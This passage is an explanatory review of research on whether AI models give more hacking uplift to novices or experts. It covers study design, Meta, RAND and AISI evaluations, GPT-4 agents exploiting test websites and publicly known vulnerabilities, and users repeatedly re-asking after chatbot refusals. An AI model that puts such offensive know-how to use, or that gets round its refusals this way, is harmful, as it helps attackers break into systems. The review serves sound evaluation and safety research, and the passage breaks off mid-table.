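# Does AI help novice or expert hackers more? The research evidence

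## How can one tell whether AI helps novices or experts more?

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions and write and explain computer code. Attackers have an obvious use for them, because breaking into a computer consists largely of reading code, finding a mistake in it and writing code to exploit it. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how much the models help, and whether they help unskilled people more than skilled ones. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than similar people do with the tools they already had, such as a search engine.

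If AI helps novices more, it mainly adds attackers who previously lacked the skill to break into systems, whereas if it helps experts more, it mainly lets existing attackers get into more systems or better-defended ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists lower expertise barriers separately from greater speed and scale. Records of real attacks do not settle whether novices or experts gain more. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' own analyses show malicious actors and state-associated groups using the tools, but knowing that an attacker used AI does not show how much worse the attack would have gone without it.

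In this research, a novice has no experience in offensive security, which means breaking into systems rather than defending them. An expert has professional or competitive hacking experience. The exact definitions vary by study. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's security evaluation of its Llama 3 models, used criteria for experts that included professional work attacking systems, practice in hacking competitions and certificates in practical hacking. It counted everyone else as a novice, whatever their job. Those novices were technical staff at Meta, so some may well write software for a living, and results about them may not apply to someone who has never used a command line.

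The kind of AI matters too. A chatbot answers questions while the person does the work, whereas an agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out the steps itself. Researchers often test both kinds with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string of text called the flag. Some studies instead use an attack chain, a series of steps that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal.

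### Testing models, asking experts, comparing people

The easiest evidence to gather comes from tests of a model working alone. Researchers give the model CTFs or technical questions and count how many it gets right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, ran tests like this in 2024, with no would-be attackers taking part. It graded whether a model complied with a request, answered correctly and completed the task (AISI, 2024).

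In expert judgement, a specialist reads a model's output and estimates how useful it would be to an attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early finding about novice hackers in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) also rested on expert judgement, with no comparison against people working unaided. The weakness is that the specialist has to guess what a novice would do with the output. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. AISI warned that models are often wrong and may leave a novice worse off.

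Only an experiment with people measures uplift. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with AI and give the same tasks to a control group without it. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is good evidence that the AI caused it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because the difference can also be zero or negative. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the AI does the tasks alone. If the AI alone scores as well as people using it, the participants may have done little more than pass on its output.

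A control group is harder to keep away from AI than from a trial drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI-written answers. Participants can also open a chatbot at home. Either kind of exposure makes uplift look smaller than it is. Participants also differ in how much they have used AI. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in people who had never used generative AI, and possibly more in the same people six months later. If expert hackers are also practised chatbot users, researchers can mistake the effect of prompting skill for an effect of hacking skill.

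To show who gains more, an experiment also needs to test both novices and experts, each with and without AI, on the same tasks. In biology, for example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that a model raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But it measured uplift only in novices, so we can't tell whether experts would have gained more from the same model, or nothing.

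### Hard tasks and skilled users

Test designers often label a challenge by the people they wrote it for, such as high-school or university students, the levels that AISI used in 2024. We can't infer from the label whether a model that solves the challenge helps novices or experts more. An expert can hand the easy work to a model that solves only school-level challenges and save an hour, while a beginner may get nowhere because the rest of the attack is still beyond them.

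The inference fails for hard tasks too. A model that solves very difficult challenges may help experts most if somebody has to steer it and check its work, but it may help novices most if it needs no steering, since experts could already do much of that work themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent solved hacking challenges from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A novice might have been able to do the same, but the researchers ran the agent themselves, so they didn't measure how much it helps novices.

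### The same result, read three ways

Suppose researchers run a perfect experiment, with all the right groups, in which AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30% and experts' from 60% to 85%.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Experts | 60% | 85% | 25 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

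Experts gain more in percentage points, but novices gain more as a ratio, because their success rate triples. The odds ratios of the two groups are almost equal. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The novices' odds rise from 10/90 to 30/70, a factor of 3.9, and the experts' from 60/40 to 85/15, a factor of 3.8. Experts gain more by the reduction in failures, because AI removes more than 60% of theirs and only 22% of the novices'.

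Whether a treatment appears to help one group more than another can depend on how the effect is measured. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip trouble. Scanning cut the share of infants treated from 97% to 68% where doctors' suspicion was strong, and from 32% to 28% where it was moderate. The two effects differed very clearly in percentage points and odds ratios, but not significantly when measured as ratios of the shares treated. The choice of measure matters most when the groups start far apart, as novices and experts nearly always do. White and Elbourne therefore recommend that researchers choose the measure before they analyse the data.

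Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks with different scoring, but it favours people who start with low scores. They give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. Nobody who already succeeds more than 20% of the time can achieve a fivefold gain in success rate, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The experts in the table therefore could not reach that threshold, however much AI helped them.

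Percentage points convert directly into numbers of successful attacks, so they are the better guide here. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025) make the same argument for public health in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, but note that reporting guidelines ask for both absolute and relative figures. Readers need both, if only to interpret headlines. For example, novices in the biology experiment were reported to be "4.16 times more accurate" with a model, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose a little over threefold, or by about 12 percentage points.

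### How many people it takes

Chance affects the comparison even after researchers have settled on a measure. The novice gain minus the expert gain is 20 minus 25 in the example, or minus 5 points. That difference depends on four success rates, each with its own error.

Suppose each of the four groups has 40 people, 160 in all. The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance from the truth that chance alone produces. For a success rate p among n people, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. When one estimate is subtracted from another, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors (Altman and Bland, 2003, *Interaction revisited*). The standard errors here are 8.7 points for the novice gain, 9.6 for the expert gain and 12.9 for the difference between the gains. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, so the estimated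 difference is minus 5 points, give or take about 25. The true difference could be anywhere from experts gaining 30 points more than novices to novices gaining 20 points more than experts.

The experiment would find a gain of 20 points for novices, with a margin of error of 17, and 25 points for experts, with a margin of 19. This would show that AI helps both novices and experts, but not which it helps more. Reducing the margin of error on the difference between the two gains to 5 points would take about 1,000 people per group, or over 4,000 in total. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

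*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself. With two equal groups, each group's gain is estimated from only half the participants, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines the error in both, so the standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Halving it requires four times as many participants. This assumes the difference between groups is as large as the overall effect, and smaller differences need far more.

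Small samples also make it easy to mistake a difference in statistical significance for a difference in benefit. If experts in the example instead went from 60% to 75%, their 15-point gain would have a margin of error of 20 points and would not be statistically significant, while the novices' 20-point gain still would be. It would be wrong to conclude from this that AI helped novices and not experts, because the difference between the gains is 5 points, with a margin of error of 26 points. Altman and Bland warn that a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not amount to a significant difference between the groups.

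*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects pursuing statistical power in uplift studies and recommends a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Such a description can show where novices get stuck, which a success rate does not show, but it is much less useful for deciding whether novices or experts gain more.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

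The choice of task can hide a real difference or create a false one. If a task is too hard for everybody, all groups score near zero with or without AI, and any uplift disappears from the results. This is called a floor effect, and it happened in a trial by the research institute RAND, where nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

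In the opposite case, a ceiling effect, experts who already succeed 95% of the time can gain only 5 points, while novices at 40% can gain 60. Novices will probably seem to gain more, which looks like skill-levelling, a narrowing of the gap between weak and strong performers when both use AI. Yet the same model might have helped the experts a great deal on harder work. The problem grows as models improve. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be approaching saturation, and once everyone with AI solves every challenge, novices gain more simply because they started lower.

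Measuring a whole attack chain instead of single steps can again reverse which group appears to gain more. In a hypothetical attack with five independent steps, AI raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 40% to 60%, and an expert's from 80% to 90%. The novice gains twice as much at each step. But the novice's chance of completing the whole chain rises from 1% to 8%, while the expert's rises from 33% to 59%, a gain nearly four times as large in percentage points. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they favour scoring sub-tasks for a similar reason: a single pass or fail at the end leaves out most of what happened. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises researchers to check for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot study.

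### From test scores to harm

Equal gains on a test may not lead to equal increases in harm, because there are fewer experts than novices, and experts attack harder and more valuable targets. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts each attempt one attack, at the success rates in the table, AI adds 200 successful attacks by novices and 12 or 13 by experts. The experts' extra attacks still do more damage if each is more than 16 times as harmful as a novice's. The difference could easily be that large if the experts cause power cuts and the novices deface websites.

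Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that sophisticated attacks at scale require expert-level capacity, which attackers have struggled to assemble. He argues that AI will raise the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by easing that shortage. If he is right, a modest gain for experts could matter more than a large one for novices, and one could not tell this from a CTF score.

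## What did the 2024 tests show about unskilled attackers?

The best-known tests of 2024 did not include novices. University researchers let GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, attack test systems by itself, and AISI combined similar tests with the opinions of security specialists. These results are now outdated. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote 157 working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in a test called *ExploitGym*. The dispute over what GPT-4's results meant for novices still matters, because the same doubts arise whenever researchers test an agent without the people who might use it.

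### GPT-4 against flawed websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent around GPT-4 and had it attack websites containing 15 different flaws. The sites had working databases but ran in a closed test environment. In this kind of agent, the model picks an action, such as opening a page, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. GPT-4 had a web browser, a command line and a tool for running Python code. The researchers also gave it six public documents about web attacks and a detailed prompt that urged it to vary its approach, but they did not tell it which flaw to look for.

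GPT-4 had five tries at each of the 15 flaws, with up to ten minutes per try, and a flaw counted as exploited if any try succeeded. It exploited 11: all four that the researchers rated easy, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. About 43% of its tries succeeded. GPT-3.5, an older model, exploited one flaw, and eight open models exploited none.

Counting an attack as a success if any of five attempts works makes sense when the attacker can fail without anybody noticing. Even the security researcher Chris Rohlf, a sharp critic of the paper, agrees that this is often realistic for websites. He wrote that failed attacks do end up in a site's logs, but that public sites often receive tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes (Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*).

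The agent did much worse on real websites. Fang and colleagues picked about 50 that looked old and poorly maintained, and GPT-4 found a cross-site scripting flaw in one of them. Such a flaw lets an attacker plant a script in a page that other people open. The site held no personal data, so the researchers saw no concrete harm. Rohlf called the flaw unexploitable, which the researchers had not said, but he was right that finding one flaw in about 50 sites chosen because they looked vulnerable is a weak result.

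The most useful result about novices comes from runs in which the researchers took away some of the agent's help. Without the six documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73% to 13%, or two flaws in 15. Removing either the documents or the prompt was enough to stop it exploiting any of the hard flaws. Much of the agent's success therefore depended on people who knew which documents to choose and what instructions to write. A novice who just asked GPT-4 to attack a site would have had neither. But the agent took as few as 85 lines of code, and once a specialist shares a finished agent, its users don't need to know how to build one.

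### GPT-4 against publicly known flaws

In April the same group moved from purpose-built websites to flaws in real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) used 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that the target system's owner has not yet patched. The agent received the CVE description, a short public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, for 14 of them. The remaining flaw came from an academic paper. The agent had much the same tools as before, plus web search.

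GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five tries, the widely reported 87%, but only 40% of single runs succeeded. It failed on one of the remaining two flaws because it could not navigate the program's menus, and on the other because the detailed description was in Chinese. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw, or 7%.

The sample was small and not random. The researchers could only use flaws in open-source software that they managed to reproduce. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) suspected that this selection explained much of the result, since flaws that are easy to reproduce are probably also easier to exploit. The 87% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all public flaws that GPT-4 could exploit, although Dark Reading's headline, *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), came close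 to presenting it as one.

Fang and colleagues also estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, based on an average of $3.52 in GPT-4 usage per run and a 40% success rate. They put an expert's labour at $25, assuming half an hour at $50 an hour, but did not time any experts. The $8.80 excludes the work of building the agent and checking by hand whether each attack had worked. Without the agent, a novice would probably have looked for a free exploit or given up, rather than paid an expert.

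### Would existing tools have done as well?

Rohlf mainly objected that the website tests had no baseline. Security testers already had sqlmap, which automates attacks on website databases, and Burp, a toolkit for testing web applications. He wrote that such tools could find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by brute force, and that GPT-4 seemed to need about as many steps as the tools, or slightly fewer.

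This objection holds. Four of the 15 website flaws were forms of SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a site's database to run commands. The free tool sqlmap automates this kind of attack. GPT-4 exploited three of the four flaws, but nobody ran sqlmap on the same sites, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything that sqlmap did not. Rohlf also thought the success rates were low for a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train. That objection is less convincing, because the attacker pays only for the runs, which cost a few dollars each.

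In April the researchers ran two existing tools, ZAP and Metasploit, and neither found any of the flaws. This only partly answers the objection. The tools could not run on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. Metasploit is also largely a library of ready-made exploits for users to choose from, so using it as a scanner leaves out much of what it offers. And the agent had descriptions of the flaws, which a scanner cannot read.

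| Who or what | Had the description? | Result on the 15 flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 agent | Yes | Exploited 13 |
| GPT-3.5 and eight open models | Yes | Exploited none |
| GPT-4 agent | No | Exploited 1 |
| ZAP and Metasploit | No | Found none; could not run on several |
| Rohlf, searching the web | Yes | Found public exploits for 11 |

The scanners exploited no flaws, which is best compared with the one flaw GPT-4 exploited without a description. A difference of one flaw means very little. The 13 flaws GPT-4 exploited with a description should be compared with how many a person could exploit using the same description and a search engine. Nobody ran that experiment, but Rohlf's own search comes closest.

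### Did the agent reuse public exploits?

Rohlf found exploits for 11 of the flaws, and most of these exploits were only a few lines long. He wrote that they were easy to find because the official US vulnerability database linked to them. The agent could also search the web. The Register, which had corresponded with Daniel Kang, the senior researcher on both papers, reported that such agents can follow links in CVE descriptions. GPT-4 may therefore have found and run someone else's exploit.

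Of the 15 flaws, 11 were newer than GPT-4's training data, and the agent exploited nine of those. It could not have memorised exploits for them, but it could have looked them up.

The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so it must have exploited at least two for which he found none. But four of the flaws were older than GPT-4's training cutoff, and it exploited all four. If the flaws without a public exploit were among those four, GPT-4 may have learned about them in training. It may have worked out several exploits for itself, but these counts alone can't establish that it worked out any.

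Rohlf ran his own small test, giving GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. This is weak evidence because he doesn't describe giving GPT-4 a live system to probe, as the researchers did, and an agent might have found the missing detail by trial and error.

The researchers' runs without descriptions also give him some support. GPT-4 correctly identified the flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, which suggests that the description, or the pages it led to, supplied a good part of the exploit. Fang and colleagues said the agent did poorly because, without a description, it tended to settle on one type of attack and never go back to try others. Both explanations could be true.

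The researchers don't report a run with the descriptions but without web search, though one would have done much to settle the matter. Outsiders could not check either, because the researchers shared their prompts only on request. For the April paper, OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts. Rohlf thought publishing them would put nobody at risk, since attackers probably had similar tools already. Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, also asked for the code when Gregory (2024) interviewed him for IBM. Even if the researchers had good reason to withhold the prompts, they could have published a list of the web pages the agent opened, which would have given attackers very little and answered much of the criticism.

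Newer agents have developed exploits without a public one to reuse. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan set agents to work on a flaw that had no public exploit, and they developed exploits by reading the source code, debugging and trial and error. The objection about reuse therefore applies only to GPT-4 and to tests where the answer may be found by searching online.

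### What a novice could have gained

Suppose first that GPT-4 mostly ran exploits that other people had written. Novices could already have downloaded those exploits, so GPT-4 would help them much less than the 87% figure suggests. It might still help some novices who couldn't find the right exploit or get it working on their target. Rohlf himself thought GPT-4 was good at combining existing pieces of code and automating tedious work. Experts have tedious work too, and they might use the time saved to attack more systems. In that case, it isn't obvious that novices gain more than experts.

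If GPT-4 instead wrote exploits from the descriptions, novices could use it to attack a system after a flaw becomes public but before anyone publishes an exploit. Previously, only attackers who could write their own exploit could do this. An expert would save perhaps half an hour, so novices would benefit more, at least for simple flaws like these.

In either case, the novice needs more than the agent. The researchers had already matched each description to a system with that flaw. A real attacker has to find an unpatched system and work out which flaw it has, and GPT-4 was poor at identifying flaws on its own. In the abstract of their next paper, which Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the researchers acknowledged that earlier agents performed poorly on real flaws they had not been told about, and reported that teams of agents could exploit some of them.

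Kang expected unskilled attackers to benefit. He told The Register that agents would make exploitation much easier for everyone, and that future models would probably be far more capable than anything then available to "script kiddies", who rely on other people's tools. He told Dark Reading that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". These remarks imply that novices would gain more than experts, but he had tested neither group. He also proposed a restricted model for the public and another model for authorised developers, according to the Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*.

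In his interview with Gregory, Yang, by contrast, saw language models as a co-pilot and training tool that could take a person through an attack step by step. He expected the best human hackers to be faster. He thought the 87% figure was overstated, partly because it depends on the number of tries. The researchers had reported the 40% figure for single runs, but most press coverage left it out.

There was little sign in 2024 that any of this had changed real attacks. Yuval Wollman, president of the security company CyberProof, said in ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* that talk of ChatGPT on criminal forums had risen by hundreds of percentage points but had not yet led to more effective attacks. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) found no drastic increase in phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money) attributed to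 language models. But victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote a message, so an increase caused by language models might have gone unnoticed.

### AISI's findings

AISI studied whether language models could help novices, but it did not test any novices. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it worked with the security company Trail of Bits, whose experts split a cyberattack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a flaw or extracting data. They scored the models on each task against expert performance. In February 2024, AISI concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" on which the models could make a novice more capable or faster.

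The finding is cautiously worded and hard to use. AISI kept the details of its methods confidential and did not say how many tasks it meant. Its one example was a model inventing a convincing persona for a fake social media account, which concerns disinformation more than hacking. The finding also rests on the experts' estimates, without a control group.

In many cases, AISI's testers got about the same information from a chatbot as from a search engine, though the chatbot was sometimes faster. But a chatbot might help a novice when a search engine doesn't, because it can also coach a user and suggest what to do when a step fails, which is when a beginner is most likely to need help. The advice was frequently wrong, however, so AISI warned that a model might leave a novice worse off. An expert would catch more of the errors, so 2023 models may well have helped experts more than novices on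 tasks where the models often made mistakes. AISI also judged that people with relatively little skill could get round the models' refusals.

In May AISI published results from five unnamed public models. It gave them 83 CTFs written for high-school students, 12 written for university students and 10 new ones that its own experts wrote and kept private. The models worked as agents, with a command line and tools for running code and editing files, and had three attempts at each challenge. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university ones, they sometimes reverse engineered a file, which means working out what a program does without its original code, but they made no progress on any other type of problem.

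Models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so they were unlikely to be repeating solutions from their training data. This is modest evidence of independent problem-solving, but firmer than the one-day tests provide. AISI cautioned that the public challenges were educational and might not cover the skills that matter most in real attacks.

This test involved only models, so it gives no direct evidence of which users gain. In the same post, AISI said it was running randomised trials with human participants for chemistry and biology, but for hacking it planned only longer and more realistic tasks for the models.

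## In experiments with people, who improved more?

Meta ran a hacking trial with human participants in 2024, and AISI later commissioned a larger one from RAND. In RAND's trial and in an academic experiment on reading code, less skilled people seemed to gain more, although the difference in RAND's trial could easily be due to chance. Data from hacking competitions partly suggest the opposite, since skilled people seem to direct AI better and the best teams that use it are much faster than the best teams that don't.

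### Meta's test of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* tested 31 experts and 31 novices, all Meta employees, on breaking into practice machines. Even the novices had to be familiar with the Linux terminal. Each person spent an hour on one machine with a search engine, then an hour on another with the search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest of the Llama 3 models. The model was an unmoderated chatbot, and participants copied text between it and their terminal. Meta counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the machine to taking full control of it.

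Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%. Experts completed 6% fewer with it. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Here it was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, so chance could easily explain both changes. Novices who reached the same phase in both hours were about nine minutes faster with the model, and experts were just under two minutes faster. No novice took full control of either machine.

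The main weakness is that everyone worked without the model first. By the second hour they had warmed up and could reuse techniques from the first machine, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. They may also have been tired or, if the session overran, rushed, which would make it look less helpful. Meta randomised which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines shouldn't matter much, but this doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of AI. Practice probably helped novices more, since experts already knew the basic techniques. The fixed order could therefore have made AI appear to help, and to help novices more, even if neither was true.

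Participants' opinions of the model were a poor guide to how much it helped. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the experts said they had learned faster with it, but people who rated it highly were barely more likely to have worked faster with it. The study is now mainly of historical interest because Llama 3 405B is far weaker than current models.

### RAND's randomised trial

RAND avoided the order problem by randomly assigning about half of its 157 participants to work with AI and the rest to a control group. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three attack chains, with tasks in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group had chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the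 challenges, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

The trial compared novices with technical participants, a more skilled group that included some people with a security background. It had no expert hackers, because AISI wanted to study attackers below that level. So even if its figures are accurate, the trial can't show whether novices gain more than experts.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and the 13-point difference between the two gains is even less certain. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 39 people. That is slightly fewer than in the worked example earlier, where the margin of error on such a difference was about 25 points. The harder chains don't show which group improved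 more, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI.

Speed showed the same pattern. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but again the results were not statistically significant. The figures also cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the finishers. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, their long times would make 2.2 an underestimate of the true gain in speed.

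Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimates for novices may reflect skill-levelling. That is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it because the results are also compatible with technical participants gaining at least as much as novices.

### Help with getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, and they think AI gave people some basic skills, motivation or both, so they continued with the rest of the chain. A beginner who doesn't know which command to type first may stop there, even if they could have done some of the later steps. Technical participants mostly know how to begin, which would explain why they gained less.

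Another explanation is that the chatbots may have been able to answer the first questions but not the later ones, so novices gained early on because that was where the AI worked. Testing whether AI still helped the people who reached the later steps would not be a fair comparison, because AI had influenced who got that far.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study, offers some support for the onboarding explanation. It followed a computer science student with no experience of hacking competitions who used an AI agent on competition challenges, and found that the agent lowered the barrier to entry by giving her an overview, structure and guidance. But she was one of the two authors and had about six years' experience of running computer systems, and the study had no control group.

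If the onboarding effect is real, it matters most for people who would otherwise have given up, so Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. A trial may understate this effect, because people who sign up for a day of hacking challenges already have a reason to keep going.

### Refusals

Half of the AI users in RAND's trial had at least one request refused, and about one in five needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. This slowed them down, so the chatbots would probably have helped more without their safeguards. Refusals are unlikely to explain the lack of clear uplift in Meta's study, because its model was unmoderated.

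Refusals may also affect inexperienced users more than experienced ones. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examined a student competition in which 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the chats of people with little experience of using AI for security challenges, who made up just over half of the participants. One of them had simply asked for a target's social security number. If inexperienced attackers trigger more refusals, safeguards reduce their uplift more than experienced attackers' uplift, and a trial with ordinary chatbots will understate how much an unrestricted model would help novices.

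### Reading unfamiliar code

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues found a clearer gain for novices, but on a narrower task. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs without source code and asked them to work out what each program did and explain in writing how to obtain a flag from it. Each person had AI for one program, chosen at random, and the order of the programs was also random. Practice may have favoured AI in Meta's study, but this randomisation should have prevented that here.

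Participants read the code in IDA Pro, a professional reverse-engineering tool. The researchers added a chatbot and AI features that could summarise code, suggest names for its parts or look for vulnerabilities. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were older than those in RAND's trial.

Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the team divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% based on the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). With AI, their rate did not differ significantly from the experts'. The experts gained little, and the models' false claims about vulnerabilities misled some of them.

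AI was especially good at recognising standard algorithms, such as common ways of encoding or encrypting data. One novice said it had identified some of these "almost instantly", leaving more time for the interesting parts of the program. An expert may recognise such code at a glance, and so save less time. AI also added many names and comments to the code, but the number it added had no clear link to how well people understood the program. People who wrote more names and comments themselves tended to understand more.

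The experiment is good evidence that AI helped these novices, but they were not beginners. They averaged two years of reverse engineering experience, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers had recruited people who already used language models for this work. The measure is a rate, so it can rise because people finish sooner, even if they understand no more. With only 24 people in each group, the results do not establish that novices gained more than experts or that AI made the two groups equal.

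Participants also didn't carry out any attacks, and they couldn't run the programs. Understanding code is an important part of finding new flaws, but an attacker also has to write a working exploit.

### Does it take skill to use AI well?

If using AI well takes skill, experts could gain more even though they need less help. The most detailed study of this, by Tang and colleagues, followed 41 people, most of them undergraduates, through a 24-hour competition with 17 new challenges. Participants could use an AI assistant built on Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 of the messages. There was no group without AI, so the study can't measure how much AI helped, but it shows how people used it.

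Players with more experience of using AI to solve security challenges succeeded in 62% of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 27% for less experienced players. Players of all levels often pasted in a whole challenge and told the assistant to solve it. Those on the weakest teams tended to do this repeatedly without adding anything new, which worked only 13% of the time. Players who knew more about hacking could tell the assistant what they suspected and give it the relevant error messages.

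Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a person had solved with AI, so the comparison also reflects practice at security challenges. Still, AI experience seems to matter in itself. Among people with plenty of it but little hacking knowledge, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge.

Some beginners learned quickly. One participant with no experience in any of the competition's subjects asked the assistant to explain things, then used the answers to give it better tasks. The participant solved several challenges and came second among the players with no experience, but said afterwards that the biggest obstacle was not knowing what to ask.

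The models could do more than most people got out of them. Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents, which write their own prompts, on the same challenges with the same models. The best agent would have finished second. Its developers then gave it occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two more, enough for first place. On one of these, a person with reverse-engineering experience noticed that the agent was wasting effort trying to get a program to run, and told it to read the code instead. A novice might not have noticed. So agents may remove the need to write good prompts, but people who can tell when an agent has gone wrong may still get more out of it.

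### Hack The Box's competition data

The largest dataset comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used human-supervised AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The teams competed on 36 challenges over three days in November 2025.

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human-only teams |
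| --- | --- | --- |
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The AI teams' advantage in challenges solved shrinks towards the top of the ranking, while their advantage in speed grows. Hack The Box's press release described the last speed figure as "up to 4.1x more output", which is misleading because the elite AI teams did not solve four times as many challenges. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

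The press release also reports that weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI and often got stuck in unproductive loops. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) explains that the comparison is with similar human-only teams. Its headline goes too far, because the company says that AI also helped the lower-ranked teams solve more challenges. The overall speed figure is also in doubt. The company's briefing reports that the AI teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average.

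These comparisons are between different teams, which chose whether to compete with AI. Those that did may already have been more skilled or more committed. The company also grouped teams by their final rank, which AI had already affected. An AI team in the top 5% might consist of elite hackers, or of average ones with an excellent agent. If the company ranked the two sides separately, the top 5% of AI teams is only six teams. The 4.1 is therefore not a measure of how much faster an elite team becomes when it starts using AI. We also can't conclude from the shrinking advantage in solve rate that novices gain more, because the same gain produces a larger ratio for a team that starts with a low score. Strong teams may still have gained more in percentage points.

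Hack The Box concludes that companies should train their staff in both security and AI. It sells training, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, although the advice may well be right.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Less skilled group | More skilled group | AI | Who worked with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | Technical staff | Expert hackers | Chatbot | Everyone, in the second hour |
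| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | Technical participants | Chatbots | A random half |
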